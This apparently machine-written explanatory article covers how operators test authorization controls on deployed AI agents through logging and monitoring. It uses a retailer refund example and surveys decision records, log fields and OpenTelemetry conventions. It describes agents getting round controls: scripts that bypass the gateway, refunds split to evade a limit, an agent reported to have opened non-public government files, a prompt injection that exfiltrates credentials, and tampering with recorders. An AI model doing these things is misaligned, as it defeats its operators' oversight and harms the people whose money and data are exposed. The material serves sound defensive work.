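# Logging and monitoring to test authorization controls on deployed AI systems

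## What is being tested, and what a log can show

An AI agent is a model that calls tools in a loop to act on other systems and complete a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code and update records, and they give each agent permission to do only certain things. An authorization control enforces those permissions. An operator tests the control on a deployed system by logging what the agent tries to do, how the control responds and what happens next, then comparing the log with the agent's permissions.

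Such testing is more necessary for agents. In a conventional program, the code fixes in advance which component calls which. An agent puts together its sequence of actions at run time, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. It does so from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Nobody can list beforehand all the requests that the control will have to allow or deny.

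### Tool calls and permissions

A language model produces only text, so other software, called the harness, has to act on its output. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The harness gives the model a list of tool definitions, and the model emits a structured call with a tool name and arguments. The harness then runs the call and returns the result, which may influence the next call. The paper counts any such request as a tool invocation if it makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. Authorization therefore applies to looking up an order as well as to paying out money, though the stakes are lower for a lookup.

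In an invented example that later sections also use, a retailer runs a support agent that chats with customers. The agent may read the current customer's orders, refund up to $100 on its own or more with a supervisor's approval, and send email only to the address on file. But the refund tool accepts any order number and any amount, and the mail tool accepts any address. Authorization determines which of these possible calls the agent may make.

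Authorization determines whether a request is allowed, while authentication establishes who is making it. In the documentation for Cedar, a language for writing access policies, the authorization question is "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?" For a refund, the principal is the support agent acting in one customer's chat, the action is the refund, the resource is the order, and the context includes the amount and any approval from a supervisor. If a customer persuades the agent to open another customer's order, the request is unauthorized even though the agent's login is genuine.

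The principal is often the hardest of these to identify, because an agent acts on other people's authority. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers: the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. A user may ask for something the organization prohibits, and the organization may install tools that a particular user has no right to use. A log that records only "the support agent" therefore doesn't show whose permission the agent was using.

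### The decision point, the enforcement point and the reference monitor

Most designs divide the control into a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. The decision point, which may be a rule engine, a classifier or a person answering a permission prompt, evaluates a request against the policy and returns true or false. The enforcement point holds the action until that answer arrives. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes the messages between the two. Under the standard, a request that gets "false" must not go forward. If the evaluation of an individual request fails with an error, the decision defaults to false.

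For agents, the natural place to enforce authorization is the tool call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts a gateway or proxy in front of the tool server and adds a third possible decision, review, which sends a lawful but consequential action to a human. The retailer needs this for refunds above $100. The design also records every decision, whether or not the action proceeds. A tester depends on this record because a log of only executed actions would contain no denials.

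*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how such a control handles a single action. When the agent attempts an action, the monitor builds a description of it from the action type, the tool arguments and the surrounding messages, and sends this to a policy engine. If the engine returns "allow", the monitor releases the action to the tool. If it returns "deny", the monitor withholds the action and returns a denial message to the caller, so the agent can learn of the refusal and may try something else.

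The requirements for a monitor of this kind date from a report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The report dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might be a malicious user with a legitimate account. It adopted the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorized types of reference. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

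Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while it performed input and output for the user, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, it was far too large to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

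A control on an AI agent can fall short of each demand. If the agent can edit the file that holds its policy, the control is not tamper-proof. If a script can reach the payment service without passing through the gateway, the control is not always invoked. A control that uses a language model to classify calls has trouble meeting the third demand, because nobody knows how to test a large neural network completely.

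Anderson's concept takes authentication for granted. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) also notes that a reference monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, and that the absence of other paths to the same action remains an assumption about each deployment. A tester therefore needs to know what policy the control should enforce and whether anything bypasses it.

### Intention, policy and control

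The retailer's intent, its written policy and its deployed control can each permit different things. Suppose the retailer intends to refund at most $100 per order, but its written policy sets a limit of $100 per refund. A control that allows two $90 refunds on one order follows the written policy, even though the $180 total exceeds the limit the retailer intended.

The other kind of gap opens between the policy and the control. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient, Alice, and the written policy records both limits correctly. The system then issues the agent a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential, quite properly, and would deliver anything to anyone. Every component has done its own job and the restriction has vanished between them. Zhou and Zhang state the condition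 that such a system breaks roughly as follows:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ Allowed(P)

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those credentials and rules let through, and α translates the results into the policy's vocabulary, so that a web request becomes "refund of order 5512". The condition is that the policy permits everything the implementation lets through. A control that denied every request would meet this condition but be useless, so a tester also has to check that authorized work gets through.

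Any test compares two of these three things, and its result is hard to interpret without knowing which two. A tester who compares the control with the policy treats the policy as correct and looks for actions where the control departed from it. Before either can be compared with the intention, someone must establish what was intended. *Reparo* (2026) treats this as the problem of the test oracle, the source of the expected answers, and notes that building one usually requires a specification of intended behaviour or a trusted reference policy. In an application it examines, no single document held the full policy. The README gave some requirements in prose, the schema defined the possible actions, comments recorded exceptions, and the code determined what the policy engine would receive.

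Much of the research only compares controls with policy. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) finds that every enforcement paper in its collection assumes that a trustworthy author wrote a correct policy, and tests only whether the system enforces it. None studies a policy author who grants too much access by mistake, or under time pressure because a narrow grant takes more work to write. A clean result from such a test would reassure the retailer about its gateway but would not reveal the mistake in its refund rule.

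Some of this checking needs no running system. Reading the configuration shows which rules it contains, and can reveal a missing or contradictory one before the agent makes its first call. A proof covers more, including requests that nobody has sent. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language whose checks run in a compiled core with machine-checked proofs. The proofs apply to the matching code that the deployed system uses, and they hold even for argument values that nobody listed.

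They still rest on assumptions, which Shivakumar and colleagues list. The layer that translates the policy and dispatches the calls must work correctly, the tools must do only what their declarations state, and every relevant send or write must pass through the monitor. The policy must also contain the right rules. In their example, an agent is supposed to send the public fields of a confidential report to Alice once. A policy that checks only whether the text is public will also let the agent send her unrelated public text. Requiring the text to come from the sanitizing tool helps, but the agent can run an attacker's text through that tool, and the policy will allow the result.

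Testing the assumptions about deployment requires observing the running system. Observation can show which policy version was in force when the agent made a call, whether the call reached the enforcement point, and whether the refund tool paid out the amount in its arguments. It covers only what happened while someone was recording, and a log can't show whether a rule was followed unless it contains the fields that the rule mentions. An operator therefore has reason to both monitor the system and read the policy, even with a proof or a year of clean logs.

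### Attempt, decision, completion and effect

A single refund produces up to four separate events, and a useful record keeps them apart.

| Event | Definition | A $60 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The agent requests an action | The agent calls the refund tool with an order number and $60 |
| Decision | The control answers the request | The gateway allows it under the $100 rule |
| Completion | The tool carries the action out | The payment service processes the refund and returns a success code |
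| Effect | Something changes in the world | $60 arrives on the customer's card |

One of these events does not guarantee the next. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cautions that even a cryptographically signed decision record does not establish that the action took place, or that every access went through a check. An allowed call may fail inside the tool, or its outcome may stay unknown. Zhou and Zhang observe that if a purchase request times out, the purchase may already have gone through, and a retry could buy the item twice. Withdrawing the agent's permission then blocks the retry but does not reveal whether the first request succeeded. The log should therefore record the outcome as "unknown" until the service confirms whether the request succeeded or failed.

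Usually, the control allows an action and the tool completes it. A log entry recording this is, on its own, little evidence of whether the control works, because an authorized refund would have gone through with no control in place. If the action was unauthorized, the control made a false allow, but the entry looks the same as one for an authorized action, so a reviewer has to compare it with the policy to find the error.

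An action that the control denied and that never happened is better evidence, because it shows that the control was connected, received the request and refused it. The denial may still have made no difference to the outcome, for instance if the payment service would have rejected the refund anyway because the customer had already been refunded. It may also have been a false deny, in which the control blocks an action that the policy permits, such as a refund the retailer meant to give.

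Logs are harder to interpret when a control denies an action and the agent gets the same result by another route. Suppose the support agent requests a refund of $180, is denied, and then makes two refunds of $90. Both are allowed if the limit applies to each refund, but the second is a violation if the limit applies to each order. In either case, a count of decisions will show one forbidden request blocked. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes a real case from 2026, in which an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and opened non-public files. This happened on June 18, and Services Australia, the agency concerned, heard of it on September 10. To catch such cases, a tester has to track the resource as well as the request, and check after each denial whether the agent still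 moved the money or opened the file.

The last combination is an effect with no attempt on record. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls records only the actions that the agent declares. If the retailer also gave its agent a tool for running scripts, a script could issue a refund by contacting the payment service directly, and the log would show that a script ran but not that a refund was attempted. A lost log entry would leave the same trace, so a missing attempt may mean either that the agent got past the control or that the recorder failed. Detecting the gap requires comparing the log with an independent record, such as the payment provider's ledger.

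### Why successes and denials are weak evidence

In one month the retailer's agent makes 40,000 attempts, of which the control allows 39,000 and denies 1,000. Refunds account for 3,000 of the attempts. The control allows 2,900 of these, and the log records all 2,900 as completed. A refund that waited for a supervisor counts as allowed or denied according to the supervisor's decision.

Those 2,900 completed refunds cannot show that the control works. If someone had switched it off for the month and the agent had still followed the rules, the log would contain the same 2,900 entries. A working control makes a difference only when the agent attempts something unauthorized, and a log of legitimate successes contains no such attempts. Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that a normal benchmark run can leave excessive access unused and therefore undetected. But a single unapproved $250 refund in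 the log would prove, if the record is accurate, that the control let through something it should have stopped.

The 1,000 denials are more informative, but they do not give an error rate. Let u be the number of unauthorized attempts and d the share of them that the control denies. Let a be the number of authorized attempts and f the share of those that it denies by mistake. The log supplies two equations for these four unknowns:

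u + a = 40,000

ud + af = 1,000

The same monthly totals, including 1,000 blocked requests, could come from a perfect control that received exactly 1,000 unauthorized requests or from a poor one that received 2,000, stopped only 500, and also blocked 500 legitimate requests. The poor control would have let through 1,500 unauthorized actions. To tell the two apart, someone has to check individual requests against the policy.

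If the following month brings no denials, the agent may have attempted nothing forbidden, perhaps because the harness had stopped offering it the tools it would have misused. Alternatively, the control may have loaded an empty policy, or been left in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them and logs no refusals. It may be denying requests while the recorder drops the entries, or the forbidden actions may be taking a path that never reaches the enforcement point. In the equations, ud is zero when either u or d is zero, so a count of zero is consistent with both a well-behaved agent and a control that isn't working.

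Anderson reached a similar conclusion about "tiger teams", the groups that organizations used to break into their own computers. He wrote that if a team failed, all anyone could say was that the system's security was unknown, though he knew of no team that had yet failed. A month with no denials is weaker evidence than a tiger team's failure, because the team has at least tried to get in. If that month follows one with 1,000 denials, the retailer should check the control before concluding that the agent's behavior has improved.

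## Writing rules that a log can decide

Forty thousand attempts a month are too many to check against the policy by hand. A program can do most of the checking if each rule is a test on fields that the log contains. It helps to write these tests before building the recorder, because they determine which fields it has to capture.

### From a policy sentence to a test

The retailer's policy includes the sentence "a refund over $100 needs prior supervisor approval". To check a refund against it, a program needs five fields: the amount, the order, the approver, the time of the approval and the time at which the refund was executed. The test is then:

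For every refund r with amount(r) > $100, there is an approval p such that

order(p) = order(r), approver(p) is a supervisor, and approval time(p) < execution time(r)

The tester has to settle several details that the sentence leaves open. Amounts must be in one currency. The approver must have been a supervisor at the time, so the tester needs a dated list of supervisors. If the clocks on the approval screen and the payment service differ by a minute, a refund issued ten seconds after its approval may appear to come before it.

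The test also accepts some refunds that the retailer would probably reject. If a supervisor approves a $120 refund on order 5512, that approval also covers a $900 refund on the same order, because it doesn't specify an amount. It also covers any number of refunds on that order. To rule this out, the retailer has to change both the policy and the log to include the approved amount and link each approval to a single refund.

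### Comply, violate or undecidable

Suppose the recorder leaves out the approval time. An entry shows a $180 refund on order 5512, executed at 14:05 and approved by Dana, a supervisor. The refund complied with the rule if Dana approved it at 14:02, but violated it if she approved it after the fact, at 14:30. Both histories produce the same entry, so neither analyzing the entry nor recording more refunds in the same format can show which one happened.

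*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper on what a record must contain before anyone can establish whether an agent complied with policy and who was responsible. It gives each structural policy, meaning a rule that a machine can check, a verdict of comply, violate or undecidable. Undecidable means that the record lacks a field needed to check the rule, not that nobody has checked it yet.

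The paper also defines a decidability rate:

decidability rate = (rules with a verdict of comply or violate) / (all rules)

If a log can't decide two of an operator's five rules, the operator's rate is 3/5. The rate weights every rule equally, so an operator could score 4/5 even if the one rule that can't be checked is its only rule about money. An operator with no rules scores 1 by convention. The rate is therefore useful only alongside the list of rules.

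Nian and colleagues then prove that a rule is undecidable if some field it requires is missing from the record schema of every step that could help to decide it. These steps include the approval steps if the rule concerns approval. The proof pools all the fields recorded at these steps. Deciding the rule requires the pool to contain every required field, but the missing field was never recorded at any of them.

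The paper concedes that this is not a deep result, but its practical consequences are large. Omitting one field from the schema disables every rule that uses it, however many events the operator logs. Later analysis can't recover the missing information unless there is a trace of it elsewhere. For example, the order of entries in a reliable log might show that an approval came before a refund, even without a timestamp.

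The proposition holds in only one direction, because a log can contain all five fields and still not be enough to decide a case if the amount comes from one refund and the approver from another. The tester needs all five fields for the same refund, so an identifier that joins the records is in effect also required.

The proof also treats every field as necessary in every case, which is stricter than a real test needs to be. A $60 refund complies with the rule whatever its approval time. If 200 of the retailer's 2,900 completed refunds were for more than $100, the other 2,700 could still be decided after the approval times were lost. So could any of the 200 that nobody approved, because those would be violations. A tester should therefore report verdicts for individual actions as well as for whole rules.

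That last verdict depends on how the log records a missing approval. A blank approver field may mean that nobody approved the refund, or that the recorder failed to write the name. Nian and colleagues find the same ambiguity with whole phases of an agent's run, and suggest that recorders may need to mark explicitly where each phase starts and ends. For approvals, the recorder can write "none" when it has confirmed that no approval exists and "unknown" when it cannot determine whether one does.

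### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Some rules cannot be checked one call at a time. Suppose the retailer forbids its agent to send email after reading a customer's saved card details in the same chat. The email may look harmless by itself. Nian and colleagues describe a similar rule, which forbids external network calls after the agent accesses a class of data unless it sanitizes the data first.

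To check that an agent sends no email after reading card details, a program goes through each chat in order. It sets a flag when the agent reads card details and reports a violation if the agent sends an email while the flag is set. If the policy allows sanitization, the program clears the flag when the sanitizing tool runs. The log must contain a chat identifier, a reliable order of events and a label for the class of data in each read.

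*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in agent platforms that accept outside tools, describes an attack that shows why these rules are needed. A developer asks a coding agent to summarize recent GitHub issues and update a project's documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows. It reads a file of cloud credentials, sends the contents to an outside server and deletes the repository's history. Because the agent has the developer's privileges, each step is an ordinary action, and the log shows a series of apparently legitimate tool calls. A rule that covers the sequence would catch the transfer, even if the policy allowed the read and the network call separately.

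The order of steps is only a rough guide to where data went, though. An agent that reads card details and then emails a delivery date breaks the retailer's rule, even though it leaks nothing. The rule also misses leaks in which the agent saves the card number to its memory and emails it in the next day's chat. Nian and colleagues point out that traces record what each step did but not what it relied on. To test whether the card number itself left the company, the operator would need markers that follow the data from the read to the send.

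Running totals also depend on earlier calls. To test the retailer's intended limit of $100 in refunds per order, a program must add up every refund on the order. If the log starts on March 1 and the order dates from February, the total may be incomplete. A short retention period can therefore make this rule impossible to check, even when every entry has the right fields.

### Rules that need a judgement of intent

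The retailer might also tell its agent to do only what the customer asked for. No log field can show whether the agent obeyed. In the coding example, most people would agree that "update the documentation" does not include deleting the repository's history, but they would be interpreting the developer's words. Nian and colleagues leave such rules outside their framework, such as a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. They list making these rules decidable as an open problem.

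A log can still support a human judgement if it keeps the customer's request next to the calls that followed. It should also record the reviewer's name, verdict and reasons, because another reviewer may disagree.

An operator can also turn part of the rule into a structural one. At the start of a task, the harness could fix a scope, such as "order 5512, refund of one item, at most $60", and log it. A program can then compare every call with that scope. Someone still has to judge whether the scope matched the request, but only once per task. An error at this stage affects every later verdict. If the customer only wanted a delivery date and the scope allowed a refund, an unwanted refund would pass the test.

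### A record for each event

The retailer's rules call for a record of each of the four events: attempt, decision, completion and effect. All four records should carry the same call identifier, a chat or run identifier, the time and the clock it came from, the user, the agent and its version, and the chain of delegation between them. Each record also has its own fields.

| Event | Additional fields | Example |
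|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Tool name, arguments as the agent sent them, canonical form of the action | Refund tool, order 5512, $180 |
| Decision | Answer, policy version, matched rule, facts the control relied on, approver and approval time | Allow, version 12, "over $100" rule, Dana at 14:02 |
| Completion | Arguments as executed, execution time, result: succeeded, failed or unknown | $180 at 14:05, succeeded |
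| Effect | What changed, external reference number, source of the observation | $180 credited, payment reference, provider's ledger |

The call identifier matters most when similar actions occur close together. If the payment service doesn't receive it, a tester has to match refunds by order, amount and time, and could easily confuse two $90 refunds on the same order.

Without a policy version in the log, the tester might judge a March refund by April's limit. The matched rule shows when a correct decision came from a rule other than the one being tested. If the gateway denies an unapproved $180 refund because of a temporary ban on weekend refunds, the denial is correct but provides no evidence that the approval rule works.

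The decision record also needs the facts that the control relied on. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) makes the case for this with robots and vehicles. Its record of an authorization event includes the system's estimate of the world and the supporting evidence, along with the action, the constraints, the decision and any fallback. In one example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 meters per second needs 0.95 meters to stop, but its view is blocked and it has only 0.8 meters of reliable clearance. A control with an out-of-date map could still let the robot proceed. Only a record of the map data would show that the rule was sound and the input was wrong. A gateway that checks refunds against an out-of-date total has the same weakness.

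A control may also modify an action before releasing it, so the completion record also includes the arguments. If the gateway cuts a $180 request to $100, a log with only the attempt would show a violation that never happened.

### Recording who the agent acted for

Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill (a packaged set of instructions and code) to call an outside service. The service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A assigned the task or that B chose the skill while running.

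Gaps like this can prevent an auditor from judging compliance as well as responsibility. Suppose the retailer's support agent passes refunds to a sub-agent, and the log shows only that the sub-agent refunded order 5512. The policy permits refunds only on the current customer's orders. The entry does not identify the customer whose chat led to the refund, so the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the refund followed the policy.

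The remedy is to record the whole chain, here from the refund tool back through the sub-agent and the support agent to the customer. Nian and colleagues count an action as fully attributed only if every link can be recovered from the log. They measure a partial chain backwards from the immediate executor, so a missing link in the middle excludes everyone further back.

Recording names is not enough because, as Chen and colleagues observe, authority can change as it passes between the user, the model, its memory and its tools. A customer's request for a $20 refund may become a general permission to issue refunds by the time it reaches the sub-agent. The log should therefore record the permission that one party gives the next at each handover. The harness or gateway should take this information from credentials rather than from the model's own statement about whom it is acting for, which may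 come from text that an attacker planted.

Existing tools do only part of this. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that members of their group developed. It logs the tool name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, but it identifies only the immediate executor and the session, and its record of the chain behind them is incomplete. The paper also discusses a proposal for signed delegation tokens, which can show who received permission at the moment of authorization but do not cover the rest of the run.

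### One form for equivalent actions

The same refund can appear in one request as "$180.00" and in another as 18000 cents, and the order number may be written as "5512" or "#5512". A control that compares text may deny one version and allow another. A tester who searches the log for repeats of a denied request may also miss the second version. Writing equivalent actions in one standard way, called a canonical form, addresses both problems.

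The control in *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) applies this idea by converting each proposed action to canonical form and computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the resulting text. In the paper's example, three requests to send the same email differ in the order of their fields, a trailing space and an empty metadata field, but all three produce the same hash. The conversion took a median of 0.42 milliseconds on one developer workstation, which is short compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

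Deciding which differences to ignore is harder. If the conversion ignores too few, it treats equivalent actions as separate. For example, the retailer might have one tool for refunds and another for store credit, and an agent that is denied the first could use the second. Ignoring too many differences merges actions that should stay separate. A trailing space rarely matters in an email, but it can make a file name refer to a different file. Scripts are even harder to compare, because no program can determine in general whether two scripts do the same thing. The log should therefore keep the original arguments as well as the canonical form, so that a tester can check the conversion.

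The hash also can't replace the call identifier. Faramesh executes each hash only once, and Fatmi reports no double executions when 64 parallel workers sent a million duplicate requests. This keeps the retailer from paying twice if the agent retries a refund after a timeout. But a customer who returns two identical $20 items from one order is owed two identical refunds. If the canonical form contains only the tool, the order and the amount, the second refund will have the same hash as the first, and Faramesh won't execute it.

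### How far observability can go

In Faramesh, a tool runs only when it receives a signed authorization for that action. Fatmi argues that agents need a mandatory checkpoint of this kind and that observability, the collection of logs and traces from a running system, cannot replace it. According to Fatmi, observability cannot prevent an action, determine what a control should have blocked, or explain why an action was allowed.

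A log entry written after a refund can't stop it, so the claim about prevention is right, but the claim about what should have been blocked goes too far. If a trace shows that the $180 refund went out at 14:05 and that Dana approved it at 14:30, the tester knows that a control should have stopped it, even if the retailer had no checkpoint. By the reasoning of Nian and colleagues, whether the tester can tell this depends on which fields the recorder captured, and an ordinary logging tool can capture all five.

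Fatmi's replay example relies on the same principle. It evaluates a recorded action again with the same policy and state and gets the same decision, to wait for a human. With a stricter policy, the decision becomes a denial. The sample record contains the action's hash, the policy version, a hash of the system's state, the decision, the time and a link to the previous record. Nobody can reconstruct an action or a state from its hash, so a replay also requires stored copies of both. The sample record also omits the user, the agent and the matched rule.

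Fatmi's argument about explanation holds. Ordinary traces can show that a refund complied with the policy, but they can't show that the gateway checked the refund against it. Testing the control as well as the agent's conduct requires a decision record from the control.

Decision records are also limited, because they reflect whatever policy the control applied and omit any action that ran without a decision. To look for such actions, Fatmi had to observe the component that executes actions, so Faramesh's evaluation depends on observability too.

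The results of that evaluation are hard to interpret. Fatmi's score is 1 minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid authorization. It was 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 with deliberate attempts to bypass the control. By this formula, some actions ran without authorization. Yet Fatmi also reports that none of 10,000 direct tool calls succeeded, and attributes the shortfall to faults, malformed requests and probes that the test introduced. Fatmi, who works for the company behind Faramesh, ran all the tests on a single machine, so they provide little evidence about deployed systems.

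### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

An operator that already collects traces will probably use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes the data that software reports about its own operation. A trace is made up of spans, each a timed record of one operation with named attributes. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI include a span called execute_tool, which records one run of a tool.

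The sample tool-call span in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* contains the call identifier, the tool's name and type, and the operation name, but no arguments. The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines fields for a tool call's arguments and result, with a warning that both may contain sensitive information. A refund span modeled on the sample would show that the agent used the refund tool but would omit the order and the amount, so the log could not show whether the refund complied with the $100 rule.

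Other content is opt-in, so the recorder omits it unless the operator turns it on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes four fields opt-in: the model's input messages, its output messages, the system instructions and the tool definitions. The output messages are especially useful for testing a control because they contain each tool call as the model requested it, with its arguments and the same call identifier that appears on the execute_tool span. A tester can match these identifiers to list the calls that the model requested but no tool carried out. If the gateway denies a call before the tool runs, there may be no execute_tool span, and the output message may be the only record of the attempt.

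The conventions cover roughly half of the schema that authorization tests need.

| Field | In OpenTelemetry's generative AI attributes |
|---|---|
| Call identifier and tool name | Yes |
| Agent identity and version, conversation identifier | Yes, where available |
| Arguments and result | Defined, with a warning about sensitive content |
| User and chain of delegation | No |
| Decision, policy version and matched rule | No |
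| Approver and approval time | No |

Spans can nest, so a trace may show that the support agent called the refund sub-agent, but it won't show what the support agent permitted the sub-agent to do. TinyFish's commentary on the conventions, *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, argues that such gaps exist because the conventions are meant to help developers find bugs, and that auditors and compliance teams also need authorization records and evidence of approvals. Operators can add custom attributes for these, but no standard ensures that two companies will use the same names or give them the same meanings.

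The standard is also unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. As of August 21, the repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. Greptime (2026) lists the name changes by version, including one in version 1.37 that replaced the attribute for the AI system with one for its provider.

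If a field is renamed, a test that looks for the old name won't find it. OpenTelemetry advises existing recorders built on version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep their old format by default, so two services in one company may use different names for the same field. The operator should log the version of the conventions with each record and translate the names before running tests.

### What redaction costs

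The arguments of a tool call are often the most useful and most sensitive part of the record. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with data-minimization requirements such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. But every field that an operator removes makes some authorization rules impossible to check from the log, and the operator can work out in advance which ones.

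The retailer could replace order numbers and email addresses with keyed hashes, which are computed with a secret key. Equal values still produce equal hashes, but someone without the key can't recover an order number by hashing every possible number. The table shows which of five rules remain decidable under four treatments of the arguments, assuming all other fields are intact.

| Rule | All arguments removed | Orders and addresses hashed, amounts removed | Hashes plus an "over $100" flag | Hashes plus exact amounts |
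|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds over $100 need prior approval | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds only on the current customer's orders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email only to the address on file | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No email after reading card details in the same chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds on one order total at most $100 without approval | No | No | No | Yes |
| Decidability rate | 1/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |

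The card rule can still be checked after every treatment because it depends on tool names, data labels and the order of events. To check the two hashed rules, the tester must hash the retailer's order and customer records with the same key used for the log. Both the logged values and the records must be in canonical form before hashing, or a capital letter in an email address would look like a violation. Hashing would also make it impossible to check a rule about part of a value, such as a ban on email to certain domains, unless the recorder kept the domain separately.

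The flag only shows whether a refund was small under the limit in force when it was recorded, so if the retailer lowers the limit to $75, it cannot test last month's refunds against the new rule. The recorder must also calculate the flag itself, using the original arguments. If it copies the gateway's assessment, a gateway that misreads $180 as $18 will mark the refund as small, and the test will repeat the mistake.

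OpenTelemetry lets recorders filter or shorten messages, and a shortened list of recipients might omit the one address that violated the policy. Unless the recorder marks the list as shortened, the test will return "comply" when the correct verdict is "undecidable". Removing the text of emails affects none of the five rules in the table, but a reviewer could no longer judge whether the agent wrote only what the customer had asked for.

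The retailer could instead encrypt the original arguments and give only the testers access, while everyone else works with a redacted log. Nian and colleagues consider restricted access and several cryptographic methods plausible, but they have not established which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. Before choosing, the retailer can measure the loss on its own data by running its rules on a small sample of full records, redacting the sample and running the rules again. If a verdict changes to "undecidable", the redaction removed detail that the rule needs. If it changes from "violate" to "comply", the test has made an error.

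## Choosing where to record: harness, gateway, operating system or target service

When an agent requests a refund, the harness sends the request to the gateway, which checks it against the policy and forwards it to the payment service. The operating system of the agent's machine handles every program, file and network connection on that machine. An operator can record at any of these four places, and each record covers a different part of the refund.

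Two refunds show the differences. In the ordinary one, the support agent calls the refund tool for $60 on order 5512, and the gateway allows it. In the other, the agent bypasses the gateway by running a script that calls the payment service and refunds $180 on the same order without approval. The second refund works only if the script can find a valid key for the payment service, perhaps in a settings file.

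### In the harness

The harness receives the $60 request as soon as the model produces it, along with the conversation that led to it. A recorder there can save the exact arguments, the chat identifier and the customer's words, and later the result that the tool returns. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), most research systems record from inside the agent's software, while some intercept traffic at an outside boundary.

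Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes a log of this kind for an agent that handles incidents in cloud systems. The agent logs one event with the tool name and arguments when a call starts and another with the output when it ends, and both carry the same call identifier. A separate event records a person's approval or rejection. The fields listed for a tool call don't include a policy version or a matched rule, so a tester would have to get those from the control.

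Operators of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can attach their own recorder through hooks, which are commands or web requests that the harness runs at fixed points. One hook runs before each tool call and another after it, except for calls that end a conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2025, the second hook runs only if the tool succeeds. Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* lists separate hooks for calls that fail and for calls that the automatic permission classifier denies. Without those two hooks, the log would show a denied refund as an attempt with no outcome.

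The harness is also a good place to record delegation. In Anthropic's traces, a sub-agent's tool calls nest under the call that started the sub-agent, so the whole chain appears together. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that Claude Code's exported events include the user's email address and whether a tool call was approved automatically or by the user. The operator has to turn this export on.

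The $180 refund is much harder to find in this log, which records only a command to run a script. A reviewer might notice the refund if the arguments include the script's text, but the agent could instead run a file it wrote earlier. The entry also doesn't prove that the script did anything. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a shell command in an agent's log doesn't establish that the corresponding process ran.

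The recorder also runs beside the agent. If the agent's scripts use the same account as the harness, they may be able to change the hook settings, stop the recorder or delete its file. Sending each record to another machine immediately protects entries made before any tampering, but not later ones. Central settings can make tampering harder. On machines with managed settings, Claude Code may remove export addresses and credentials that a developer has set, according to Anthropic's *monitoring usage*. Microsoft keeps a separate log of changes to the agent's own cloud resources, including the resource that stores its action log.

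Recording here takes little computing time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for an action log with tamper-evident links between its entries. At that size, four records for each of the retailer's 40,000 monthly attempts would take up about 82 megabytes, not counting the text of the chats. It takes more effort to protect those chats and to update the recorder whenever the harness changes.

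### At a gateway

The $60 refund reaches the gateway as a structured call. The gateway also evaluates the policy, so it can record the decision along with the policy version and the matched rule. If the payment service's response returns through the gateway, the gateway can record the completion too. Amazon, for example, lets operators attach policies to a gateway for agents' tools. If the control is instead a permission prompt in the harness, the harness has to record the decision.

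The gateway doesn't normally receive the conversation. Unless the harness attaches the customer's identity to the call, the gateway can't check whether order 5512 belongs to the customer in the chat. It also has no record of calls that the harness rejected before sending them.

The $180 refund does not appear in the gateway's log because the script never contacts the gateway. The retailer can close that route by keeping the payment key on the gateway and blocking all other connections from the agent's machine to the payment service. The script would then fail, but the gateway's log would still not show the attempt.

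An agent can't easily alter the gateway's records if the gateway runs on another machine under a separate account. The agent then controls only the contents of the calls it sends. However, the operator has to route every tool through the gateway and keep the gateway running. If it fails, either the tools stop working or their calls go unchecked.

### In the operating system

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program, open a file or connect to a network. A recorder at this level can therefore capture the script and its connection to the payment service, whichever tool the agent used to start the script. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also argues for tracking processes and files in the kernel, because application logs cover only the events that the application's instrumentation exposes.

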